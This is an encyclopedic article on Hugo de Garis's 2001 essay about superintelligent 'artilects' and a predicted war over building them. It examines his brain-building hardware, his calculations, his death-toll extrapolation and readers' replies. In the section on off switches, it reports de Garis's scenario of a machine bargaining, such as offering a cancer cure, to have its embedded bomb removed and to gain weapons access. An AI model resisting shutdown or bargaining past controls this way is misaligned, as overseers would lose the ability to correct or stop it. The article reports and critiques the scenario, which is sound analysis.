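# Hugo de Garis's essay "Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?" (2001)

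## The author, his laboratory and the website in 2001

*Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* is a short essay by Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist. It appeared on 26 February 2001 on KurzweilAI.net, a website about the future of technology that had opened four days earlier. At the time, de Garis led a group trying to build an artificial brain at Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels. He argued that machines could one day be trillions of trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as humans, that humanity would split over whether to build them, and that the split would lead to a war that would kill billions.

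De Garis used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine far more intelligent than any human. He hoped to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain", and he presented his warning as coming from someone who was "part of the problem". Much of the essay's authority depends on his own part in the work, so what he had actually built matters.

### From physics to brain building

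De Garis, who was 53 or 54 when the essay appeared, started out in theoretical physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew him a little, wrote in his profile *Hugo de Garis* that de Garis had worked with the quantum physicist David Bohm before turning to artificial intelligence. De Garis finished his doctoral work in Brussels in the early 1990s. It was on neural networks, which are webs of simulated brain cells that each add up their incoming signals and fire if the sum passes a threshold. He bred his networks with a genetic algorithm instead of designing them by hand. Such a program repeatedly scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst, and copies the best with small random changes.

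The method worked well on a small scale. He got a simulated pair of stick legs to walk, and then a four-legged creature, Lizzy, to walk, turn, peck at food and mate, with a separate network for each behaviour. But every network he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and he and the engineer Michael Korkin recalled in *An artificial brain* (2001) that the practical limit was about a dozen. In the summer of 1992 a colleague in Virginia told him about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. De Garis realised that if the string could be random, he could evolve circuits directly in the chip, at electronic speed.

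He pursued the idea at ATR, a Japanese telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, where he headed the Brain Builder Group from 1993 to February 2000. He left Japan angry at what he described to Goertzel as its "suppression of big egoed individualism", and took the project to Starlab.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

This work produced the CAM-Brain Machine. "CAM" stands for cellular automata machine, a grid of cells that each change state at every clock tick according to the states of their neighbours. De Garis developed the design at ATR, and Korkin's company Genobyte, in Colorado, built the hardware using 72 reprogrammable chips.

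To make one small network, or "module", the machine began with a cube of 13,824 blank cells and a string of about 91,000 bits, the "chromosome". The bits steered branches as they grew from each neuron, until the branches filled the cube and touched one another. The machine then fed test signals into the finished network and compared its output with a target signal that a human engineer had chosen. Networks with a smaller total deviation scored higher. The machine repeated this for a population of up to about 100 chromosomes over several hundred generations, so a single run grew and tested tens of thousands of networks. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, put the time for a run at about a second. The best comparable machine of the day, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, needed up to 69 minutes.

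The winning network was stored in memory, and the process started again for the next one. Human "brain architects" were to decide what each module should do and which outputs should feed which inputs. The memory had room for some 64,000 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, which is the basis for de Garis and Korkin's figure of about 75 million neurons. In its second mode, the hardware cycled through all the stored modules at 130 billion cell updates a second, fast enough in principle to control a robot in real time. They planned to use it to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors. They chose a kitten partly because they expected a cute robot to attract press coverage, which would help bring in funding.

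A single module could perform only modest tasks. In software simulations before the hardware was ready, de Garis and colleagues evolved one circuit that took in a constant value and output half of it, and another that traced three periods of a sine curve. De Garis and Korkin also showed a module following an arbitrary curve, but acknowledged that it did so fairly well only for a limited time. Longer behaviours would need several modules working in relay.

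Goertzel admired the machine, which he rated as equal to 10,000 Pentium III computers at its one task, but he saw a limit in the way it learned. An engineer had to specify the exact output that a network should give for each input. This is easy for halving a number, but nobody can list the right answers for learning how to deal with other minds, which was Goertzel's example. Much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence can't be specified this way either. De Garis himself told Goertzel that real AI was "still many decades away" and that "we still haven't a clue how the brain works". He expected progress to wait until scientists could scan a brain in detail, perhaps a decade or two later.

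### The billion neurons

In the essay, de Garis wrote that his team was starting to build a brain of nearly 100 million neurons, and that the next generation should have a billion "in about 4 years". When he launched the project in 1993, he had set 2001 as the target date for a billion neurons, and he repeated that date in a 1996 conference paper, *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*.

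The 1996 forecast relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. De Garis assumed that the density and speed of electronics would each double every two years. Over eight years, each would increase 16-fold, for a combined factor of 256, which would raise his existing machine's 200 million cell updates a second to about 51 billion. He calculated that at that rate, ten machines would take about 19 months to evolve a billion neurons, and a hundred machines about two months.

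The CAM-Brain Machine reached more than twice the speed de Garis had hoped for, and did so early, although the comparison is loose because its cells followed a much simpler scheme than the one he had in mind in 1996. But it had fewer neurons than he had planned. In a text of December 1998, de Garis and colleagues admitted that the maximum for 1999 would be 40 million, and added that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". Doubling the number of modules later raised the total to the 75 million.

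The kitten project also fell behind schedule. According to an abstract from the Krasnow Institute in Virginia for a talk de Garis gave in 1997, the machine, the robot and the plan for a 10,000-module brain would all be complete by the end of that year. The machine did not enter research use until December 1999. In an email of February 2000, de Garis wrote that it had only just started working, that he had no experience yet of joining many modules together, and that doing so was now his biggest challenge. The Guinness Book of World Records listed the machine as the world's largest artificial brain, although only the capacity for such a brain existed. In 2001 the group was still publishing its first results on how well individual modules evolved on the real hardware.

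The obstacle, by de Garis's own figures, was the human labor required. At a second per module, the machine could have evolved all 64,000 modules in under 18 hours. But a person had to think up each module's function and a way of scoring it, and de Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for that. They concluded that the first brain would take 16 people two years, and that a brain of a million modules, which is roughly what a billion neurons would require, would need about 250 engineers. Moore's law does not speed up this kind of work. The essay's forecast of a billion neurons in four years therefore depended on hiring and money at least as much as on chips.

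Goertzel reported that Starlab paid de Garis's salary but did not fund the project on the scale it needed. The machine cost $400,000, only four existed, and the manufacturer had stopped making the chip at its core. On 28 February 2001, two days after the essay appeared, the ATR laboratory where de Garis had begun the work closed. Starlab went bankrupt later that year. By the time de Garis put "Second Version, 2001" on the title page of his book draft *The Artilect War*, his address was Utah State University. The last CAM-Brain paper, de Garis and Korkin's *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2002), still had 75 million neurons in its title.

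The essay's larger thesis concerns what machines could become over a century and does not depend on any one design, so none of this refutes it. But this does affect how much weight to give de Garis's dates, because he had a record of forecasting hardware fairly well but underestimating everything else that had to be done.

### The artilect before 2001

The essay's central idea predates the machine. De Garis published *What If AI Succeeds?* in AI Magazine in June 1989. In it he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within a human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them within two. The main question in twenty-first-century global politics would then be who or what should be the dominant species. He called for a world conference on the "artilect debate".

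A companion paper, which he wrote in May 1989, came out the next year in a philosophy journal. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) de Garis compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about what splitting the uranium atom would mean for the world. He wanted a new branch of applied moral philosophy to take up the problem in good time. (In 2001 he was still trying, and reported that he was urging the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on "Artilect Ethics".)

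In the 2001 essay, de Garis wrote only that artilects might decide "for whatever reason" to exterminate humanity, but his 1990 paper was more careful on this point and gave a mechanism. An advanced artilect would experiment on its own structure, making random changes and keeping the ones that worked, much as evolution does. The same changes could alter any moral code its builders had put in, so people could never be sure that the code would last. For this reason he thought the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", which forbid robots to harm people, were useless for such machines. He granted that other machines might show real intelligence and stay obedient, but those were not what he meant by artilects.

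He also doubted that a ban could hold, because no world state existed to enforce one and each military power would fear that its rival was building smarter soldier robots. So he imagined a conflict on "a planetary and military scale" between the "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve freely, and the "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would resist them at any cost. He suggested that the Cosmists could avoid this by moving to a distant planet, building their artilects there and living with the consequences, but he immediately noted that the artilects might come back.

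By 1997 de Garis no longer expected the Cosmists to avoid war by leaving Earth. Hal Finney, a programmer who summarised a Wired interview with de Garis for a mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), reported that the Cosmists would flee into space to build their machines and the Terrans would pursue them to destroy them. Finney contrasted this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's expectation of a temporary stability, with AIs in space leaving the Earth alone for some time. He also commented, "Sounds like he's got a ways to go before his machines take over," as de Garis was then working towards a million neurons in his laboratory.

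The predicted death toll also became more definite. *Artilects & stuff*, a mailing-list post from 1999, quotes de Garis as calling a war that kills billions "almost inevitable" before the end of the century. De Garis and Korkin apparently wrote their account of the kitten's brain in 2000. Its last paragraph already makes most of the later essay's points in brief, including the choice between "building gods, or building our potential exterminators". The February 2001 essay was new mainly in where it was published.

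### KurzweilAI.net and the debate of the moment

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, was the site's chief executive and editor-in-chief. His company unveiled the site on 22 February 2001 at the TED11 conference in Monterey, California. According to the launch announcement, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), it was for "the educated lay public" and covered the exponential growth of human and machine intelligence and the eventual merger of the two. Ramona was an animated hostess who answered visitors' typed questions aloud. The site also published news, with 724 stories in 2001 by its editors' count in *Top KurzweilAI.net News of 2001* (2002).

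Much of the site was about the "Singularity", which Kurzweil defined as technological change so fast and profound that it "represents a rupture in the fabric of human history". The word usually has a narrower meaning, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. De Garis had described such a point in 1990 without using the term, calling it a "take-off" beyond which humans would seem to artilects as mice seem to us. His practical work also fitted the site, since the announcement listed artificial brains based on neural networks and cellular automata among its topics.

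The editors filed de Garis's essay under "Dangerous Futures". The announcement had used that phrase for the argument between Kurzweil and Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, over whether researchers should abandon certain lines of work. Joy had started the argument in Wired in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay on the danger that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998.

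De Garis thus joined a ten-month-old public quarrel from an odd position. Goertzel remarked that Joy's own work, on distributed computing, was only indirectly related to the technologies he was warning about, whereas de Garis was "working directly on building brains" and telling people that brain building might destroy the world.

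## The essay's argument, step by step

De Garis wrote the essay for general readers, and he went from computer chips to a world war in about 1,250 words. In the order in which de Garis presented them, his claims were these:

1. The performance of computer chips doubles every year or so, while the human brain took a million years to double its capacity. Machines will therefore probably become smarter than people this century, if people allow it.
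2. Hardware built on the scale of atoms could make artilects "trillions of trillions of trillions" of times as intelligent as humans.
3. Humanity will split into Cosmists and Terrans over whether to build artilects, which might one day exterminate the human species.
4. If the Cosmists insist, the Terrans will try to kill them to save the species. The Cosmists will see this coming and prepare to defend themselves.
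5. A major war with late twenty-first-century weapons will kill billions of people. De Garis's word for deaths on this scale was "gigadeaths".
6. The economic and military pressure to build artilects will be so great that nobody is likely to stop it.

De Garis gave a calculation only for the artilect's advantage over the brain. He supported his predicted death toll with a single number and a mention of a graph. He gave the Cosmists and the Terrans believable motives, but no evidence that people would divide this way or that the division would end in killing.

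### How much an asteroid could compute

De Garis expected electronic components to shrink to atomic size by 2020, so that one atom could store one bit. An object the size of an orange contains about 10²⁴ atoms (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). He gave a figure of 10³⁶ for an asteroid hundreds of kilometres across. He assumed that each stored bit could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, which allows 10¹⁵ switches, or "bit flips", per second. He measured both brains and machines in bit flips per second.

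If 10³⁶ atoms each flip 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is 10⁵¹ flips a second, but de Garis printed 10⁵⁵. A typo is unlikely, because he gave the total both in words and as a count of zeros. In his 1996 paper *CAM-Brain*, he had imagined asteroid computers with 10⁴⁰ components, and 10⁴⁰ times 10¹⁵ is 10⁵⁵. He probably kept an old total and changed the number of atoms.

De Garis used a figure of 10¹⁶ bit flips a second for the human brain. He explained it in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, as the product of 100 billion neurons, about 10,000 connections per neuron, and at most ten signals a second per connection. Other methods give lower figures. In *After Life*, Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina's output with a billion instructions a second, then multiplied by 10,000 to allow for the rest of the brain, which gives 10¹³ instructions a second.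 The two estimates are closer than they look, because one instruction can flip many bits.

The essay's atom count is also far too low. A rocky body 200 kilometres across contains a few times 10⁴⁴ atoms. A rock with 10³⁶ atoms would be only about 300 metres across. The table shows how much the answer depends on the figures used.

| Basis of the calculation | Atoms | Bit flips per second | Multiple of the brain |
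|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, as printed | 10³⁶ | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |
| Essay, multiplied correctly | 10³⁶ | 10⁵¹ | 10³⁵ |
| 2008 paper | not given | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |
| Rock 200 km across | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The mistakes are embarrassing for a former physicist, but they don't damage his conclusion, because even the orange would flip bits 10²³ times as fast as a brain if his assumptions held. Those assumptions are a bigger weakness in the argument than the mistakes.

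### The heat problem

Ordinary computers constantly erase information. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing 10⁵⁵ bits a second would therefore take about 3 × 10³⁴ watts, some 75 million times the output of the Sun. The orange would give off more than ten times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

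De Garis did not mention heat in the essay, although he knew about the problem. In his 2001 book draft, he warned that conventional molecular-scale circuits would get so hot that they would explode. His solution, there and in the 2008 paper, was reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

The draft explains this with a standard component called an AND gate, which takes in two bits and puts out one. The output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, so the gate has destroyed information. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs, and the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. A computer made entirely of such gates could calculate an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to its starting state. Only the copying would have to produce heat, but the calculation would take about twice as long. De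 Garis ranked this among the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century, because heat confines today's circuits to thin chips. Without that heat, he argued, engineers could build three-dimensional circuits of any size.

Reversible computers have been built. The New York Times' *A Radical Computer Learns to Think in Reverse* describes an early one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its builders included Norman Margolus, who had also worked on the cellular automata machine that de Garis used in Japan. The project's leader, Tom Knight, admitted "it would be a lie to say it's bug free", but considered it a convincing enough demonstration.

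Reversible circuits approach zero heat only when they run slowly, but de Garis's asteroid-sized computer would switch every femtosecond. Real circuits also make errors, and correcting an error means discarding information, which produces heat. If one flip in a billion erased a bit, the asteroid would still produce about 7 percent as much power as the Sun, and would vaporise. The known laws of physics may not rule out de Garis's total, but he gave no reason to think anyone could get near it.

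### One bit per atom by 2020

This forecast was far off. The densest memory chips of the mid-2020s hold around two trillion bits on a piece of silicon smaller than a fingernail, which is tens of millions of atoms per bit. Reaching one atom per bit would take about 25 more doublings, or 50 years at one doubling every two years, and chipmakers no longer reliably keep up even that pace.

De Garis was right, however, that a single atom can store a bit. In 2017 researchers at IBM did this with a holmium atom, using a scanning tunnelling microscope at a temperature close to absolute zero. He was wrong to assume that an industrial trend would continue on schedule to its physical limit. Since he expected the war late in the century, a delay of several decades would weaken his timetable more than his argument.

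### Capacity and intelligence

In an earlier article for *Times Higher Education*, de Garis claimed that artilects could have trillions of trillions of trillions of times the "computational capacity" of the human brain. In the essay, he applied the same multiple to "potential intelligence", which is a much bigger claim, and the bit-flip calculation doesn't support it.

De Garis conceded part of this. He wrote that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", "but they are prerequisites", and his team still had to work out the architecture of a brain. By 2008, supercomputers nearly matched his estimate of the brain's processing rate, but he described them as "far from being intelligent by human standards".

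In a more careful comparison in the book draft, de Garis allowed a trillion bits to simulate each neuron and calculated that an asteroid of 10⁴⁰ bits could hold 10¹⁸ human brains. He expected them to think about a million times faster than people do, so their combined output would equal that of 10²⁴ human brains. That is still enormous, but it is a million billion times less than the essay's printed ratio. It is also a better measure, since it at least counts something known to think.

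Elsewhere in the draft he instead called his estimates "TOO SMALL", because a quantum computer with 10⁴⁰ quantum bits could handle 2 to the power of 10⁴⁰ states at once. He overlooked that measuring a quantum computer yields only one result, so the enormous speed-ups apply to particular kinds of problem and not to thinking in general.

De Garis argued that the capacity could be turned into a mind because nature had already done it. A fertilised egg builds an intelligent brain out of molecules, so intelligent matter is possible, and with molecular tools neuroscientists should eventually learn how the brain works. This is a reasonable argument that machines could match people. To get beyond human level, he imagined plotting IQ against features of the brain, such as the number of connections per neuron, and extending the line. Nothing in the draft shows that the line would continue for even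 two more orders of magnitude, let alone 36.

### Why the Terrans would attack

De Garis took "Cosmist" from "cosmos" and "Terran" from *terra*, the Latin for earth. He expected building artilects to become a kind of religion for the Cosmists, compatible with science, in which humanity's destiny is to create the next dominant species. The Terrans oppose building artilects because the machines might kill everyone, and they see never building them as the only way to reduce that risk to zero.

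The essay gives no evidence for the split, but the draft includes a little. At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects. He expected about 10 percent to side with the Cosmists, but 40 to 60 percent did. He suspected that people were voting at random on an unfamiliar question, so he made his talks more frightening, but the split remained. The voters had chosen to attend a lecture on artificial brains, and raising a hand committed them to nothing. The votes suggest that a number of people would be Cosmists, but they are very weak evidence about who would fight.

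In the draft, Terrans justify their attack on the grounds that killing a few million Cosmists would save billions of people. The 2008 paper adds that the Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, because artilects could defeat any human army. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, and have their own weapons ready.

The deadline strengthens the argument, and such deadlines do arise in real conflicts when one side expects to become unbeatable. But if de Garis is right that the war would kill billions, Terrans who expect that toll can't justify the war as sacrificing millions of lives to save billions. De Garis noticed the irony, and wrote in the draft that humanity would kill itself off, "or almost", to avoid the risk that artilects might do so. But the Terrans might notice it too, and look for something short of war, such as a treaty with inspections. In the 2008 paper, de Garis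 foresaw sabotage of robot factories and the assassination of company heads, but as steps towards the war.

He would presumably have replied that only war could stop the builders. In the draft he returned to his 1990 argument about military rivalry, naming the United States and China as the rivals. This is his best reason for thinking that a ban would fail, and it doesn't depend on anyone's views about the cosmos. But it complicates his story, because if the strongest armies are on the Cosmist side, the Terrans must either fight them or take them over. A war between two rival states that are both building artilects also looks at least as likely as a war between ideologies.

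### From 200 million deaths to billions

In the essay, de Garis put political deaths in the twentieth century at about 200 million, counting wars, purges and genocides, and "extrapolated up the graph" to billions. The essay gives only one data point, but an extrapolation needs at least two. In 2008 he put the figure for the same century at 300 million.

The graph in the 2008 paper shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and "billions" for the artilect war. If deaths kept growing at the average rate between 1815 and 1945, a major war in 2090 would indeed kill between 4 and 17 billion people. The upper figure is about twice the world's present population.

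But de Garis chose these three wars because they were large and grew larger. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed at least 20 million people, as many as he counted for the First World War, which came half a century later. Adding the rebellion to the graph removes much of the steady climb. No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's death toll, so the past 80 years add nothing to the upward trend.

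Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined this question with much more data, covering 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the larger wars fit a power law, a pattern in which most events are small, a few are gigantic, and there is no typical size. In such data, a long run of small wars or a cluster of huge ones can easily look like a trend. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed. About 11 percent of them contained a period with as many large wars as 1914–1939, and about 62 percent contained a period as quiet as 1940–2003. So the rise that de Garis saw between 1815 and 1945 could well be chance.

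A constant risk of war is still worrying. Clauset put the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43 percent per century. His median forecast for a war with a billion battle deaths was a wait of 1,339 years, according to the magazine Nautilus. These figures exclude civilian deaths, so a war with a billion total deaths should come sooner, perhaps once in 700 years on the same curve. De Garis thought such a war was close to certain within one century.

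Researchers mainly dispute whether war has declined. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, saw no trend in the number of conflicts over 500 years. In a chapter of Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he and Cirillo argue that the risk has not fallen and that simple averages understate it. By contrast, HumanProgress' *A New Entry in the Decline of War Debate* presents an analysis in which researchers find a decline after 1950 once they divide deaths by world population and include civil wars. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall. Neither side argues for the steep rise that de Garis's argument requires.

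The record of past wars can't settle de Garis's point about weapons, because it may be a poor guide if future weapons are much deadlier. Still, the great powers have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons for more than half a century and have not done it, so destructive capacity alone doesn't determine how many people die.

Whether the war is a civil war also affects how large it is likely to become. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars grow. They found that wars become large mainly because the fighting intensifies, and that very large civil wars tend to become less intense over time, while wars between states do not. De Garis's 2008 scenario is a civil war, because it starts with a Terran coup inside a world government, followed by a purge. That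 might limit its size. However, Clauset and colleagues expect less of this decline when rebels can act like a state, as in the American and Chinese civil wars, and de Garis gave his Cosmists their own army.

### What one artilect is "worth"

De Garis wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than failing to create artilects, because a single true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He admitted that this view was monstrous "in human terms".

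De Garis didn't explain the number. It is close to his ratio of bit flips, which suggests that he was measuring a being's value by its processing power. Few people would accept that measure, and de Garis probably didn't either. He said that a supercomputer of 2008 processed bits about as fast as a person, but he didn't suggest that switching one off was like killing someone. In the book draft, he valued an artilect at only "a trillion trillion" humans, a trillionth of the essay's figure, and didn't explain that number either.

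Even if artilects would have experiences of great value, the claim holds only if failing to create a being is a loss comparable to the death of people who already exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and many would say that an extermination wrongs everyone, while leaving an artilect unbuilt wrongs nobody. De Garis tried to answer this difficulty with the "big picture" of a universe with a trillion trillion stars, in which human lives last only 80 years. But an artilect the size of an asteroid would also be negligible on that scale.

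The draft offers a better argument through a story. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. There will be no animals, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis reasoned that if this seems a tragedy, so is stopping evolution at the human level. The story makes it plausible that something could be lost if artilects never exist, but it is much less convincing as a defence of risking extinction. Bacteria had no plans or children to care about, and they still live in enormous numbers alongside complex life.

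### Both Cosmist and Terran

In the essay, de Garis answered the question of which side he was on with "I'm both." He was more specific in the book draft, where he wrote "publicly I'm Terran", because he was warning people, and "privately I'm Cosmist". He reasoned that a complete Cosmist would keep quiet and build artilects, but he wanted humanity to have the chance to stop them. He also had a personal reason to take mass murder seriously, because the Nazis had killed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz.

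Yet de Garis would not stop working, because he argued that brain-like computers would be too useful to suppress for the next 30 years or so. They would clean houses, teach children, provide sex and help experts make decisions, and the danger would come only later. He has a fair point that a distant risk doesn't require an immediate halt, but it conflicts with his claim about economic pressure. If useful machines create an industry too powerful to stop, waiting 30 years means deciding when stopping is hardest. He also wrote that the artilects' rise was probably inevitable and that he saw "no way out" of the war, so it is unclear what he thought a warning could achieve.

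The original essay ended with de Garis saying that he was glad to be alive now, because he at least would "die peacefully" in his bed, but that he feared his grandchildren would be caught up in the artilect war and probably destroyed by it. He had made the same remark on the Discovery Channel in 2000, and he quoted it in his 2008 paper. A mirror of the page preserves the remark, but it is missing from a stored copy of the version on Kurzweil's current website.

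## How early readers answered the essay

Readers could answer the essay on KurzweilAI.net's forum, Mind·X, and a mirror copy of the page preserves their posts. The thread is a poor guide to public opinion because the writers are not a representative sample, and few of them gave names. The posts are undated, but references to September 11, the Iraq war and the iPod show that people were still posting well after 2001, probably until the middle of the decade. Several posts are signed "UTSC Student", which suggests that a university class had to read the essay and that some of the answers may have been coursework.

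De Garis also printed readers' letters in his 2001 book draft, each with a reply. Most of the writers had come across his ideas in earlier articles, a lecture or a CNN report, but they were answering the same argument. He chose which letters to print, but they raise many of the same objections as the forum posts, so he doesn't seem to have left out the difficult ones.

### The Extropians

Some earlier reactions to de Garis's ideas come from the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free them from ageing and other human limits. When Finney described the ideas there in 1997, he did not dispute either the prediction of godlike machines or the prediction of a war over building them.

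Two years later a subscriber called den Otter posted *Artilects & stuff*, in which he quoted de Garis's prediction and added that he "couldn't agree more", with a winking smiley. He had found a website where people could join a Cosmist team or a Terran team, both apparently headed by de Garis. "Guess I am a Terran then," he wrote, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Finding a Terran among the Extropians slightly supports de Garis, because it suggests that even people who love technology might split over artilects. But den Otter chose his side jokingly and stayed on a mailing list with people who would have sided with the Cosmists.

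### Why would a machine attack?

Many readers saw no reason why an artilect would harm anyone. People fight out of fear, greed and anger, which evolution gave them, and a machine might have none of these. One of de Garis's correspondents pointed out that humans had evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them.

A Mind·X reader called "tony b" sensibly replied that a machine needs no survival instinct to do harm, only great capability and a mission. The apes are a good example. Every species of great ape except humans is now endangered, largely because people hunted them and cleared their forests, and few of those people had anything against apes.

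De Garis relied on the Terrans' refusal to accept any risk. Elsewhere in the draft he conceded that the chance of extermination "may be remote", but the war he predicted requires only that enough people find that chance unacceptable. So readers who argued that artilects would be harmless did not refute him unless they could also convince the Terrans.

Another correspondent asked why de Garis worried about artilects when humanity had already spent fifty years perfecting ways to annihilate itself. People rarely insist on zero risk. Most have learned to live with nuclear weapons, and they might learn to live with some risk from machines too.

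### Rules, bombs and off switches

Other readers thought people could keep control. Thomas Kristan, one of the few named writers on Mind·X, wanted machines to follow rules that their builders could prove safe. Others proposed off switches. One letter writer wanted a bomb inside every machine, and another wanted "respect for humanity" written into the basic software that starts a computer, so that later generations of machines would inherit it. A third, who had written AI software for years, thought keeping the machines away from weapons would be enough.

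Critics on the forum objected that a smarter machine would defeat such precautions, and de Garis described how it might do so. A machine that knew about its bomb would have a reason to fear people. It could offer someone a cure for cancer in return for removing the bomb, and make similar bargains for access to weapons. Its owners could prevent this by telling it almost nothing about the world, but then it would be of little use.

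He also had a simpler argument against the off switch that didn't assume the machine would plot anything. An artilect might be spread across a network that the whole economy relied on. He compared switching it off to destroying the Internet and all the world's computers, which he expected would put millions of people out of work and probably starve them.

These are good arguments against adding a safeguard to a machine that is already dangerous, but they are weaker against Kristan, who wanted the proof first. De Garis rejected built-in rules mainly because evolved circuits are unpredictable, but engineers who want a proof could choose a method they understand better than evolution. The harder problem for Kristan is that competitors who didn't wait for a proof would finish sooner.

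### Software and the speed of light

Some readers argued that the real obstacle was software, because a faster chip only runs a program faster and nobody knew which program would produce a mind. De Garis had conceded much of this. The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006), a hostile review of a television programme in which he appeared, argued that software was getting worse faster than computers were getting more powerful, so the Singularity was moving further away.

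That argument has held up poorly. Over the next two decades, researchers built neural networks that learned from huge amounts of data and became more capable as they used more computing power. Hardware turned out to provide much of the solution to the software problem, although not through the brain scanning de Garis had expected.

The speed of light is a more lasting difficulty, at least for the largest artilects. De Garis explained in the essay that smaller chips are faster because signals have less distance to travel. By the same reasoning, a very large machine must be slow to coordinate. Light takes about 0.7 milliseconds to cross an asteroid 200 kilometres wide. If the asteroid's atoms switch every femtosecond, each can switch some 700 billion times before a signal from one side reaches the other, so the two sides could hardly think as one mind at that speed.

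They could do so at a human pace, because a message could cross the asteroid in less than the roughly ten milliseconds that a nerve signal needs to cross a human brain. But de Garis expected minds to run a million times faster. To be as well connected as a brain at that speed, a mind would have to send a signal across itself in ten billionths of a second. Light travels three metres in that time, so the mind could be no wider than that. The asteroid would be more like a civilisation than a single god, with room for more than a hundred trillion minds of that size.

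This undermines the essay's picture of a single artilect with the whole asteroid's intelligence. But it gives little reason to think artilects would be safer, since a machine three metres across could still far exceed human ability, and having a hundred trillion of them would not reassure the Terrans.

### Bans, and what artilects would be for

Several Mind·X readers argued that a ban on artilect research would only drive it abroad or underground. De Garis largely agreed. He thought a ban would need a police state able to search the homes of suspected researchers, and that a few hundred dedicated Cosmists in a colony could build artilects anyway. His view is plausible for research on the scale of his own. But nobody could hide the industry needed to turn an asteroid into a computer, so inspectors could police the largest machines more easily than the ideas behind them.

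One of de Garis's correspondents wanted to stop just short of the artilect. Engineers would build only machines without self-awareness, test them in front of a mirror, and destroy any that recognised themselves. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would call destroying them murder. If "tony b" was right that a machine can be dangerous without being self-aware, the test would also miss some dangerous machines.

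A Mind·X reader asked what the universe would gain from artilects. The question is awkward for de Garis because he had said that failing to build them would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. When the correspondent with the mirror asked what benefit could justify the risk, de Garis mentioned the religious pull of creating godlike creatures, the creation of the next dominant species, and the chance to work on "big things". Most of this benefits the builders. He wrote that people were too limited to know what the artilects might achieve, just as a mouse can't study general relativity. If so, people also can't know that the achievement would be worth the risk.

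### "Keep quiet and build"

A libertarian reader on Mind·X told de Garis to stop warning people and get on with building. In the draft, a friendlier correspondent, a former reporter who hoped to make robotic toys for his children, gave similar advice for tactical reasons. He warned that journalists could bait de Garis into making outrageous statements, and that a frightened public might then demand a ban on AI like those several countries had recently imposed on cloning. De Garis called this good advice and promised to tone his warnings down "a bit - perhaps" if public opinion became too negative.

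De Garis also reprinted an item from the Crypt Newsletter that called him a "technoquack" and mocked him for seeking a co-writer and a Hollywood agent while predicting the end of humanity. He admitted that the charge of hypocrisy hurt. In his reply, he asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain his work would lead to billions of deaths. His Cosmist side would push ahead, but he also found the idea "totally repulsive", and he left the question open. He denied being the kind of fanatic who would calmly sacrifice a billion people for one advanced artilect. But in the essay he had valued a single artilect at far more than a billion people, so either he didn't fully believe that figure or he couldn't face what it implied.

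### Merging with the machines

Other readers hoped to avoid the conflict. If people added machine parts to their brains and became Cyborgs, they could keep up with the artilects, and there would be no separate species to fear. One letter writer expected the natural human form to disappear gradually. Another, who had heard de Garis speak in Melbourne, thought people might find that "gradually they become us and we become them". A third suggested copying human memories into the machines, so people would feel they were still alive inside them.

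Kurzweil was the best-known supporter of merging. WBUR's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) described him as expecting that, within a few decades, computers would overtake human intelligence and then merge with it completely. The BBC science series Horizon contrasted his hopes with de Garis's fears in "Human v2.0", broadcast on 24 October 2006. According to *Introducing humans version 2.0* (van der Pool, 2006), Kurzweil expected that within 25 years engineers would have the hardware and software to recreate human intelligence. People could then improve their brains with implants, or copy their minds into machines and become effectively immortal.

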